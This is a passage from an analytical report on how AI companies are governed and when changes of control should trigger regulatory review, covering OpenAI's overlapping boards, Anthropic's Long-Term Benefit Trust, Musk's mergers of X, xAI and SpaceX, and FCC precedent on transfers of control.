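The Foundation met the requirement for a second separate director less than two months before the deadline, when it appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, are the only Foundation directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year review by campaigners who had opposed the restructuring. Two of the nine, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July.

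Christiano and Kolter have little power to decide anything, because the other nine Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. If all 11 directors vote, six votes carry a motion, so the nine shared directors could lose three of their votes and still win. They choose the Foundation's board and, through the Class N share, the company's board, so in effect they can re-elect themselves to both. For a majority of the Foundation's board to be independent of the company's, six Foundation directors would have to be people who don't sit on the company's board.

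Overlap is a problem mainly when the two bodies ought to disagree. *OpenAI Report Card* lists some cases where they probably should. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes. OpenAI has also been negotiating to buy power from Helion Energy, where Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion, and Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. A separate board could ask whether such deals served the mission, but a board made up mostly of the company's own directors would be reviewing its own decisions.

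The campaigners' verdict that OpenAI met the minimum requirement without serving its purpose seems fair, and anyone can check the number of shared directors. But the campaigners are not neutral, and their suggestion that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move is speculation. The best defense of the overlap between the boards is that directors who also sit on the company's board see its plans and finances at first hand, while a fully separate board would depend on managers for information.

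The scholar in Fortune thinks the new directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", so a future board could again make a sudden decision that hurts both investors and the mission. This is compatible with the campaigners' complaint, because the Foundation's directors may be legally free to stop OpenAI's executives and still be very unlikely to do it. Most of them also oversee those executives' plans as directors of the company.

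### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which was never a charity, built its check through a special class of shares. Its lawyers described the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust's Class T stock let the trustees elect a number of directors that would grow over time, and it had reached four of the seven before the company listed its shares. The trustees can generally remove those directors too. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one without changing their power.

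According to Popular AI's reading of the listing documents, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do have some power beyond choosing directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions, on terms Anthropic had not published. According to loops, the September 2026 charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The warning about a share transfer resembles a change-in-control notice, except that it goes to trustees instead of a regulator.

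Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to align the company's governance with its mission, since shareholders can normally elect and remove directors, and directors are often paid in shares. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for one-year terms. In July Anthropic (2026) announced that the trustees had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

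By late October four of the five seats were filled, according to Lichtenberg. The trustees were Bernanke; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month. Only Shah remained from the original five. The people who choose most of Anthropic's directors had almost entirely changed in three years, and nobody had to notify a regulator. This may be healthy, since regular turnover makes it harder for any founder to build lasting influence over the trustees. But the quality of the check depends on whom the few trustees pick to join them.

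### A majority that rarely sat

The trustees were slow to use their power. They were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but that director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board only in May 2024. Their right to elect a majority of the board began in November 2024, according to a press report quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. They seem to have reached a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, became their fourth director.

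Kreps resigned the next month, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, when loops described the board. That left six directors, three chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The shareholders' directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred investors had elected. The charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If Razavi sided with the Amodeis, Dario Amodei could therefore win a vote against all three directors the trust had chosen.

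The trust lost its board majority without anyone amending anything. One director left, and the trustees took at least four months to find another. The shareholders' directors may not have used the advantage, and there is no sign that anyone left the seat empty on purpose. Still, a regulator reading only the charter would have concluded that the trust controlled the board the whole time.

### The stockholders' power to overrule the trustees

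The drafters also let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. At first the public did not know how large the supermajority had to be.

Early versions of Anthropic's charter offered two ways to make such changes, and both became harder to use over time. The outline below follows Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), an automated summary of the charter, so the details are less certain than a lawyer's reading would be.

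| | Founders' route | General route |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | Majorities of the founders' stock and of preferred stock | 75% of voting power |
| Later period | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, with other conditions | 85% of voting power |

According to Longterm Wiki, the general route did not count non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own Class T shares. The wiki dates the start of the later period to November 2024 in one place and November 2025 in another. In both periods, the founders' votes counted toward overruling the trust, and one route required their agreement.

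A threshold that sounds demanding may be easy to meet when a few people hold most of the votes. Suppose a company, Tarn, set up a trust to choose most of its directors and let a supermajority of stockholders abolish the trust. Tarn's stockholders have 280 votes in total.

| Who votes to abolish the trust | Votes | Share | Enough at 75%? | Enough at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Tom | 210 | 75.0% | Yes | No |
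| Ines, Tom and the staff | 230 | 82.1% | Yes | No |
| Ines and Ruth | 250 | 89.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except Ines | 80 | 28.6% | No | No |

If the threshold is 75 percent of votes, the two founders can abolish the body that is supposed to check them. If it is 85 percent, they also need Ruth, the main investor. But if Tarn bought back Ruth's 50 shares, only 230 votes would remain, and Ines and Tom would have 91.3 percent of them. They could then meet the 85 percent threshold without her and without any change to the trust agreement. Tarn's board would have to approve the buyback, so directors chosen by the trust could refuse if they recognized its effect.

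Ines also has a veto at either threshold, so the investors could never remove a trust she liked. Whether a supermajority rule protects the trust from founders or from investors depends on the cap table at the time, which can change whenever the company raises money.

### Who can amend Anthropic's trust now?

After reading the October 2026 listing documents, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's founders can apparently overrule the trust if the company's employees agree. On this reading, the founders' votes count but are not enough on their own.

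In September 2026 Anthropic amended its charter, and loops found no clause in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. Anthropic could turn the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Any way to overrule the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. On October 26, Anthropic filed agreements covering the trust and the founders as exhibits to its listing documents (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

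The listing documents also describe the employees' Class E stock, which Anthropic planned to authorize once the offering was complete. Its holders would vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the company planned to give these shares tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Together with Mowshowitz's reading, this suggests that employees can protect the trust itself by refusing to join the founders against it.

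To amend the charter under Delaware law, the board must first propose an amendment, and holders of a majority of the votes must then approve it. A class of shares also votes separately if the amendment would harm its particular rights. With their Class F majority, the founders can block any amendment and supply the general majority to pass one the board has proposed. To strip the Class T share of its powers, though, they would need a proposal from the board, where the trust normally chooses a majority of directors, and then the consent of the trust as the only holder of that class.

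An amendment to the trust agreement could avoid these obstacles by changing who the trustees are, or what they can do with the Class T share, without changing the share itself. The rule for overruling the trustees therefore matters more than the wording of the charter, and a regulator reviewing control of Anthropic would need to read both the charter and the trust agreement.

The arrangement will also shift as founders leave. The Class F share disappears once too few of them remain, but the Class T share has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone. The four or five trustees, who choose their own successors, would then have the main say over a company that investors recently valued at $1.5 trillion, and they would have gained that control without a purchase.

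### Would employees stop a founder?

The employees' vote is a new kind of check, but the events at OpenAI in 2023 are a reason to doubt it. The staff there were the founder's most powerful allies, and their threat to leave forced the directors out. Employees usually know the founders personally, depend on them for their jobs, and own shares that may lose value in a fight over control. If Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the employees might well side with him.

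The founders also have some influence over who the voters are, because they lead the company that hires and dismisses those voters. Rijo reported that Class E holders lose their stock if they go to work for a competitor. This is understandable, since a rival's employees should not vote on Anthropic's governance. But researchers who resign over safety disagreements often join another AI developer, so the rule would remove some of the people most likely to vote against the founders.

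On the other hand, many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated mission, and voting on a written proposal is different from reacting over a panicked weekend. Employees who would defend a popular chief executive might still refuse to abolish the trust, and a secret ballot would make refusing easier. This is a guess, since Anthropic's employees have never faced such a vote.

### The case for a failsafe

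*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic was keeping the trust's terms private while asking the public to rely on it as a safeguard.

He then obtained the charter from Delaware and analyzed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Part of his complaint was that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the size of the supermajorities, and ideally also who controlled the voting shares and how that could change. The Tarn example shows why that last point matters. News about when the trust would gain more board seats reassured one commenter on his first post, who still worried about investors' power over the trust.

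Anthropic's drafters called the stockholders' power to overrule the trust a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions and a protection for stockholders. Without it, nobody could do anything if the trustees, who have no money at stake and elect their own successors, turned out to be incompetent, captured by an outside group or wrong. Anthropic also described the trust as an experiment, and a company may reasonably want a way out of an experiment that goes badly. The drafters set the required supermajority to rise over time, presumably to make overruling the trustees harder as the trust's power grew.

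Some way of correcting the trustees has to exist. OpenAI's experience supports this, because its 2023 directors made a drastic decision, explained it badly and nearly destroyed the organization they were supposed to guide. The weakness is in who operates the failsafe. At first it was stockholders, who might want to remove trustees for protecting the mission at the expense of profit. Now it seems to be founders and employees, whom the trust is supposed to help check.

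The trust still has some power, so Stein-Perlman's "powerless" goes too far. Unless the trust agreement provides otherwise, the trustees can remove a director at once, and the directors can dismiss a chief executive the same day, but organizing a vote to overrule the trustees takes time. The trust could force a confrontation, and a founder who wanted to avoid one might compromise beforehand. The trust probably cannot win a long fight against founders and employees who agree with each other.

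A court or regulator could operate the failsafe instead. Stockholders or founders could ask it to remove trustees they thought had failed. The attorneys general have something close to this role for OpenAI's Foundation, because it is a charity. Creating the role for Anthropic would require a new law or a voluntary commitment, and the government might use the power to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models suggests this risk is more than theoretical.

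### Dropping the public purpose

Founders can also weaken a check by converting a public benefit corporation into a conventional one. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes for this, but since 2020 an ordinary charter amendment has been enough unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. Anthropic's founders could supply the general majority by themselves, although the board would have to propose the change first.

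Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, but the company seems to have given up that status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, it had done so by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. The change affected what xAI's directors owed the public but not who owned the company, and it took more than a year to attract attention.

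## What happens when one person's companies merge?

xAI has also changed owners without Musk giving up control of it. In March 2025 it took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and in February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI. Musk controlled both the buyer and the target each time. In the fall of 2026 SpaceX and Tesla discussed a much larger merger, which they abandoned on December 7.

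### Musk's mergers since 2025

Musk had combined his companies before. In 2016 he used Tesla's stock to buy SolarCity, his solar energy company, according to KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*.

xAI bought X on March 28, 2025, according to SpaceX's listing prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). X's owners swapped their shares for xAI shares. Musk announced values of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X.

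SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, exchanging 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company.

Tesla had invested in xAI, and in March it got clearance to turn that investment into SpaceX stock. By May, Tesla held 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, less than 0.2 percent of SpaceX, worth about $2.6 billion at the offering price of $135.

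By October 21, SpaceX and Tesla had formed special committees of directors to discuss a merger (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*). They had not agreed on terms by early November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms*). On December 7 they announced that they had ended the talks because they could not agree on a price and other terms. They also dissolved the committees.

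Musk had a majority of the votes at SpaceX, xAI and X before they merged. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his voting power at SpaceX after the merger at about 79 percent in April, on 42 percent of the equity, while the June prospectus gave 85.1 percent before the listing. Most of the gap seems to come from 1.3 billion ten-vote shares that SpaceX gave Musk as pay. He can already vote them, although he has not met the conditions for keeping them. Leaving out those shares and his unexercised options gives roughly 79 percent. The listing was due to reduce his voting power only slightly, to 82.4 percent, not counting the options.

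### Why a merger may not count as a change of control

Suppose Ines, who has 71.4 percent of the votes at Tarn, also owns 51 of the 100 shares in Beck, another invented company, where every share has one vote. Tarn buys Beck and pays one new Tarn share for each Beck share. The number of votes Ines then has at Tarn depends on which kind of Tarn share she receives.

| | Ines's votes | Votes of Beck's other shareholders |
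|---|---|---|
| Beck before the merger | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Tarn before the merger | 71.4% | None |
| Tarn afterwards, if Ines receives ordinary shares | 66.1% | 12.9% |
| Tarn afterwards, if Ines receives supervoting shares | 84.6% | 5.8% |

Ines controlled both companies before the merger and still controls them afterwards, so a regulator who only had to decide whether control had passed to a new person would answer no for both.

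The merger still increases Ines's power over Beck. Suppose both companies need two-thirds of the votes to sell the business or amend the charter. Beck's other shareholders could block such a decision before the merger, but if Ines receives supervoting shares, nobody can block it afterwards. She can also move money, staff and data between the two businesses more easily, because Beck no longer has outside shareholders whose interests its directors must protect when it deals with Tarn.

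The merger could also weaken her control of Tarn. With ordinary shares, she would hold just under two-thirds of the votes there, and all the other shareholders acting together could stop her from amending the charter. A merger between one person's companies can therefore strengthen that person's control of one company and weaken it at the other. A yes-or-no test of whether the controller has changed detects neither effect.

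Like the bank exemption for existing controllers, the test makes sense where an official has already reviewed the controller. American broadcasting regulation makes a similar allowance for pro forma transfers, which change legal ownership but leave real control unchanged. But if nobody reviewed Ines when she founded Tarn or Beck, the merger may be the last obvious occasion to do so, and the test doesn't require it.

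Bank law is stricter about these mergers, at least when the buyer is a company. If xAI had been a bank, SpaceX would apparently have needed approval to buy it even though Musk controlled both, because the Bank Holding Company Act covers any action that makes a company a bank's parent. The gap in other rules therefore comes from how they define what triggers review, and Congress could avoid it for AI developers by using the bank rule's wording.

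### What xAI's lenders had agreed to

Lenders have their own version of change-in-control review. A loan or bond contract often requires the borrower to repay early, or offer to repay early, if someone new takes control, because the lender agreed to lend to a company under its existing owners. Many contracts exempt "permitted holders", a list of people who can take control or increase their stake without triggering the clause.

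xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt from X and had borrowed at least $5 billion more. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) quoted Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, who explained that the permitted holders included the principal investor, Musk, and his affiliates. SpaceX would presumably count as an affiliate, so its purchase of xAI would not be a change of control.

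Besides relying on that reading, SpaceX carried out the deal in steps through two intermediary companies in Nevada and kept xAI as a separate subsidiary. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that this structure avoided triggering the debt terms, and analysts agreed that xAI would not have to refinance while interest rates were high.

The lenders had little reason to object. xAI's bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar before news of the deal to 113.5 cents after it, because a richer company now backed them. A month later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that X and xAI planned to repay the debt in full. The structure mainly let Musk's companies choose when to repay.

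A permitted-holder clause is reasonable between a lender and a borrower, because the lender knew who Musk was and set the interest rate accordingly. A regulator who copied the clause for AI developers would exempt people whom no official had assessed.

### How the accountants treated the deal

When one company buys another, it normally records the target's identifiable assets at current value and anything it paid beyond that as goodwill. If the two companies are under common control, the buyer instead keeps the target's assets at their old book values and records no new goodwill, since an owner could otherwise inflate a balance sheet by selling something to himself at a high price.

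SpaceX used this method for both mergers, treating them as reorganizations because Musk had held a majority of the votes at SpaceX, xAI and X throughout the period its accounts covered. It also restated its past results as if the three had already been one company. The $250 billion price of xAI therefore added no goodwill to SpaceX's balance sheet.

The accounting is useful evidence of who controls an AI developer. SpaceX stated in audited accounts that one man controlled all three companies, so it would have trouble telling a regulator otherwise. The accountants needed to know only whether the same person controlled the companies before and after they merged, so they had no reason to consider whether he should.

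### How premerger law treats one person's companies

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act treats everything under one controller as a single "person". A person controls a corporation if it holds enough voting shares to elect at least half of the directors or has a contractual right to name at least half. The rules exempt an acquisition when the buyer and the target already belong to the same person through voting shares, rather than through a contractual right. The reasoning is that two companies under one owner were already unlikely to compete.

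This exemption would apparently have covered SpaceX's purchase of xAI, because Musk had a majority of the votes at both companies. The agencies do not publish every filing, so it is unclear from the public record whether the companies filed anyway.

Some of xAI's smaller investors did have to file. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) lists six deals in March between Musk and investors, who were Tesla, DFJ Growth, Gigafund and three Valor Equity Partners funds. The agencies cleared five of the deals on March 11 and Gigafund's on March 17.

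Musk's name probably appears in the premerger notice because he controlled SpaceX, since these notices name whoever ultimately controls the company whose shares are changing hands. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) instead described him as selling holdings to investors. The notice lists Tesla under its own name, which suggests that officials did not regard Musk as Tesla's controller.

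Tesla therefore needed clearance for a stake of less than 0.2 percent in SpaceX, while Musk could apparently merge SpaceX and xAI without any. This is defensible as competition law, because Musk already controlled both companies. A law meant to assess the people who control companies would need to drop the exemption, or limit it to people a regulator had already approved.

### Musk's votes in a combined Tesla and SpaceX

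The abandoned merger would have changed much more. In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*, Mullick (2026) reported that Barclays analysts estimated Musk could own about 37 percent of the combined company and have 56 percent of its votes if SpaceX bought Tesla at their valuations at the time. Under other assumptions about the new shares, he could have about 74 percent of the votes.

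The calculation starts from SpaceX's position after its listing. Its shares carried 64.3 billion votes, and Musk had 53.0 billion of them. Suppose SpaceX had issued N billion new shares to buy Tesla, each with v votes. Musk owned about 19 percent of Tesla, according to Associated Press' *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger talks after failing to agree to terms* (2026), so he would have received 19 percent of the new shares. His share of the votes would then be

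(53.0 + 0.19 × N × v) ÷ (64.3 + N × v).

If SpaceX was worth $135 a share and Tesla $1.25 trillion, N is about 9.3 billion. The result then depends mostly on how many votes the new shares carry.

| What Tesla's shareholders receive | Musk's voting power |
|---|---|
| One-vote shares for everyone | 74% |
| One-vote shares for the public, ten-vote shares for Musk | 79% |
| The same mix of one-vote and ten-vote shares that SpaceX already has | 56% |
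| Ten-vote shares for everyone | 45% |

The third row matches the Barclays estimate, though Mullick did not report which assumption the analysts made. SpaceX's existing shares carry an average of 4.9 votes each. Giving the new shares the same number is equivalent to averaging Musk's voting power at the two companies, weighted by company value, which is a natural shortcut for an analyst. It also gives him 35 percent of the combined shares, close to Barclays' 37 percent.

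The first two rows fit SpaceX's charter better, which allows the company to issue new ten-vote shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities connected to them. Giving such shares to Tesla's other shareholders would have required an amendment, which Musk could have blocked because he held most of the ten-vote class. A new parent company with different share classes could have produced another result, but only if he accepted a large loss of votes. Unless he had a reason to do that, 74 percent or more seems a better guess than 56.

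That conclusion does not depend much on Tesla's exact value. If Tesla was worth $1 trillion, Musk would have had 76 percent of the votes with one-vote shares and 60 percent with the existing mix. At $1.5 trillion, he would have had 73 and 53 percent, respectively.

Whether a merger with SpaceX would have given Tesla a new controller depends on the definition of control. On the Delaware Court of Chancery's view that Musk already controlled Tesla in 2018, he would have remained its controller. Under Delaware's narrower 2025 definition, he would probably have counted as a new controller. Premerger law would also have treated SpaceX as acquiring a company outside Musk's existing group, and both companies would have had to file.

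This merger is the strongest case of an insider gaining power through a merger, but the usual acquisition trigger would have covered it on Tesla's side, because SpaceX would have bought all of Tesla's shares. A regulator looking for a new controller at SpaceX would have found none, because Musk's voting power there would have fallen from 82 percent to about 74.

### What protected the other shareholders?

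A merger in which one person is on both sides creates a conflict of interest. Corporate law's first way of dealing with it is a special committee of directors who are supposed to be independent of that person. Musk told analysts in October that he could not interact with the two committees and did not know what they were discussing, the Associated Press reported.

The talks' failure is some evidence that the committees did their job, since they negotiated for weeks and then walked away from a deal that Musk had called sensible. Tesla's shares fell by more than 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, while SpaceX's rose about 2 percent before the market opened, according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Investors had apparently expected the deal to favor Tesla's shareholders. The committees could still form again,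 and nobody outside the talks knows how far apart they were.

Shareholder votes would have protected Tesla's investors more than SpaceX's. Pritchard (2026) explained in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* that Tesla's approval required half of all its shares, not just half of those voted. Musk held 19 percent, so holders of another 31 percent would have had to vote in favor. If about three-quarters of all shares had been voted, as in the vote on his 2025 pay award, that would have been about 55 percent of the votes cast by everyone else.

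SpaceX's investors would also have had a vote, because Nasdaq generally requires one before a company issues new shares equal to 20 percent or more of its existing stock, and SpaceX would have had to issue about 71 percent. But Musk had enough votes to approve the new shares alone. He also dominates the class of stock with ten votes per share, which must separately approve certain mergers. SpaceX's other investors would have had to rely on the committee or a lawsuit for protection.

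Both companies are incorporated in Texas, where shareholder lawsuits are hard to bring. SpaceX's bylaws let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they own 3 percent of its shares, which would cost about $53 billion at the offering price. Tesla itself owns less than 0.2 percent. A shareholder who met the threshold would still have to prove that a director or officer breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Texas also restricts mergers between a listed company and a large shareholder, but only for three years after the shareholder acquires a large stake. Musk has been SpaceX's dominant shareholder for much longer, so that rule probably didn't protect its other investors.

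The purchase of xAI had fewer safeguards because both companies were private. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) notes that a merger of two listed companies under Musk would ordinarily have involved independent committees, outside opinions on the price, a shareholder vote and public disclosure of how the boards decided. SpaceX and xAI could instead agree on their relative values within a group that Musk controlled and tell investors afterwards. The Nevada intermediaries may also have weakened the safeguards. Nevada law presumes that a controlling shareholder did nothing wrong if disinterested directors approved the deal, whereas Delaware courts have often demanded proof that both the price and the process were fair. Delaware's 2025 statute narrowed that difference.

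Directors' business ties matter in deals like this. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, runs Valor, which leases computing equipment to xAI. Under the three leases, xAI's subsidiaries must pay about $20.2 billion in total, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Reuters reported that keeping xAI as a subsidiary helps shield SpaceX from xAI's debts and legal liabilities, but the guaranteed lease payments are an exception. The listing improved disclosure, since investors could read about the leases in the prospectus before buying.

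Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware over the company's purchase of SolarCity, one of Musk's earlier mergers. After a full trial, the Court of Chancery ruled in 2022 that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023. The judge focused on what SolarCity was worth and how Tesla's board had handled the conflict of interest, because the plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had overpaid.

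Committees, votes and lawsuits are meant to protect shareholders from a bad deal. People who live near Tesla's robotaxis, rely on SpaceX's satellites or use xAI's models have no say in any of these processes. The two committees in 2026 disagreed about valuation, which a better offer might have settled. The antitrust agencies would then have studied the effect on competition, but no American official would have had to judge whether Musk was fit to run a company that combined cars, robots, satellites and advanced AI.

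## How has the broadcasting regulator told real changes of control from formal ones?

An American radio or television station needs consent from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses it, for a change of control even if nobody buys a share. Under section 310(d) of the Communications Act, nobody may transfer a license, or control of a company that holds one, until the FCC finds that the transfer would serve the public interest. The section covers transfers made "in any manner, voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly", and sets no ownership percentage that counts as control. The FCC has therefore had to decide, mostly case by case, what control is and which changes need a full review.

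### Majority control and control in practice

The FCC recognizes both de jure and de facto control. In *Public Mobile Radio Services, Personal Communications Services, Wireless Communications Services* (1998), it defined de jure control as holding 50 percent or more of a licensee's voting shares. De facto control is actual control, usually the power to dominate management. The size of a person's stake is relevant to de facto control but does not determine it.

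The best-known test for de facto control comes from *Intermountain Microwave*, an FCC decision of 1963. It consists of six questions:

- Does the licensee have unrestricted use of the station's facilities and equipment?
- Who runs daily operations?
- Who sets policy, including what the station files with the FCC?
- Who hires, supervises and dismisses the staff?
- Who pays the bills?
- Who takes the profits?

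No single answer is decisive. The 1998 decision used a similar list that also included the power to appoint more than half the board. Control can also be negative, meaning the power to block decisions, according to the FCC's *Application of SPB LLC For Renewal of Licensee for Station WABG(AM)* (2026). A founder with vetoes like Ken Moelis's might therefore count as controlling a broadcaster, although a veto alone meets none of the tests in Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder.

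The FCC has relaxed the 1963 test where it obstructed business. In *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003), the FCC called the test outdated and replaced it for wireless companies that lease their frequencies to others. The old test required such a company to keep close control of all the equipment using its frequencies, whereas the new one requires only effective control of the frequencies themselves. The agency left the old test in place for everything else.

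### The long form and the short form

Broadcasters need the FCC's consent in advance for both major and minor transfers, but the procedure depends on whether the change is "substantial." A substantial change requires the long form. The FCC announces the application, waits at least 30 days, and accepts petitions to deny it, which can lead to a hearing. A change that is not substantial, called a pro forma transfer, requires only the short form, with no waiting period and no petitions.

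The FCC generally treats a change as substantial if at least half of the voting stock moves, or if people it has never vetted on a long form end up with at least half. Several kinds of reorganization usually qualify for the short form:

- the owners move the license into a company they control, or a company passes it to its shareholders, and their relative interests stay about the same;
- a company moves the license to a wholly owned subsidiary, or the subsidiary moves it back;
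- a company reorganizes without substantially changing who ultimately owns it;
- some shareholders leave, and the interest that passes to the others is not a controlling one;
- a partner transfers less than a controlling interest.

The FCC's (2023) short-form instructions for international stations also cover a transfer to an executor when the person in control dies. They generally rule out the short form if more than half of the votes change hands, even between existing holders.

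These FCC rules would have covered some of the insiders whom bank review exempts. A television station's founder who gained a majority when her co-founder sold his shares would apparently need the FCC's consent, though a short-form application might be enough if the FCC had already vetted her.

In 1998 the FCC stopped requiring prior consent for pro forma changes at many wireless companies, after a lawyers' association petitioned for the change. The Commission reasoned that it had already reviewed whoever kept control, so an advance check served only to confirm that the change was pro forma, which did not justify reading hundreds of routine applications a year. The companies now notify the FCC afterwards, and it can rescind its approval if a change turns out to be substantial. The Commission kept the prior consent requirement for broadcasters, and for wireless companies when their management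 changes through a proxy fight, in which shareholders compete for other shareholders' votes to elect directors.

### Can a new board be a new controller?

The leading case on proxy fights began on March 19, 1985, when a group of shareholders in Storer Communications, a broadcaster governed by Ohio corporate law, told the FCC that it owned or could vote 5.3 percent of the stock. The group planned to replace the whole board with nominees who would sell the company's assets and distribute the proceeds to shareholders. It argued that it didn't need the FCC's consent, but enclosed a completed short form in case the FCC disagreed.

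Storer's management replied that the existing board controlled the company, so replacing the board would transfer de facto control and the group would have to use the long form.

The FCC's staff and its commissioners reached different conclusions within a month about whether electing a new board would transfer control. On March 29 the staff decided that it would not, because the shareholders had ultimate control. They still approved the short form to remove any doubt. In April the commissioners held that electing the new board would transfer control and need prior consent, because control includes actual working control. But they did not consider the change substantial, so the short form was enough.

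The Commission reasoned that no stock would change hands and nobody's voting rights would change. It also noted that under Ohio law, shareholders elected the board every year, and holders of 25 percent could call a special meeting to remove it. Liquidating the company would need a two-thirds shareholder vote and then a long-form application. But the Commission added a quick fit-and-proper test for the new directors by asking for more than the usual short form required. Each nominee had to disclose their citizenship, any interests in other media, and any adverse findings or consent decrees involving matters such as felonies, fraud, antitrust violations or discrimination.

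In *Storer Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the commission's decision on May 2, six weeks after the group's first letter. Nobody had appealed the finding that a new board was a transfer of control, so the judges considered only whether the transfer was substantial. They accepted that a transfer of shares or votes was a major factor, but allowed that a substantial change might sometimes happen without one. A board that shareholders can remove has less control than an executive who also holds a large block of votes.

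The court also worried about delay. Challengers often start a proxy fight only weeks before the annual meeting, so a long review could protect the directors they want to replace. Changing a regulator's procedure can therefore decide who wins.

The precedent has limits. The Commission confined its decision to the facts of the case, and the court deferred to the agency's reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The main argument also depends on shareholders being able to remove the new board. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders when most of its directors left in November 2023, so the argument would not have shown that change to be insubstantial.

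### When directors change one at a time

A company can replace its whole board over a few years without a proxy fight. The D.C. Circuit noted that the FCC did not require consent when several directors retired or resigned over the course of a year. The company only had to list the new directors in its regular ownership report.

Gradual change is harder to classify at non-stock licensees, such as many college, religious and community stations, whose boards often choose their own successors. The FCC has generally treated gradual turnover on these boards as insubstantial, requiring a short form once new members make up a majority. It opened an inquiry into such transfers in 1989 but seems never to have adopted a general rule. Under its low-power FM rules, even a sudden change of more than half the board counts as insubstantial, though the station must still file the short form.

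Anthropic's trust is similar to a non-stock licensee. A rule like the FCC's would probably have required it to file at some point as new trustees replaced the original ones, so an official would at least have known who the new trustees were.

Lenders address the same problem with continuing-director clauses in the change-of-control terms of their contracts. Under a typical clause, a change of control occurs when "continuing directors" no longer make up a majority of the board. These are the directors in office when the contract began, plus any later directors they approved.

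In a 2013 case about the energy company SandRidge, the Delaware Court of Chancery limited how boards could use such a clause. SandRidge's directors had warned shareholders that electing a rival slate could force the company to offer to buy back billions of dollars of its bonds. The directors could have avoided this requirement by approving the rival nominees. The court held that they could refuse approval only if the nominees posed a serious threat to the company or its creditors, for example because they were likely to loot the company.

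| How a majority of the directors changes | FCC, for a company with shareholders | Continuing-director clause |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders elect a rival slate | Prior consent, by the short form | Change of control, unless the old directors approve the slate |
| Members leave over several years, and the board picks successors | Ownership reports only | No change of control |
| Directors make way for a founder's allies all at once | Probably prior consent | No change of control, if the old directors approve the allies |

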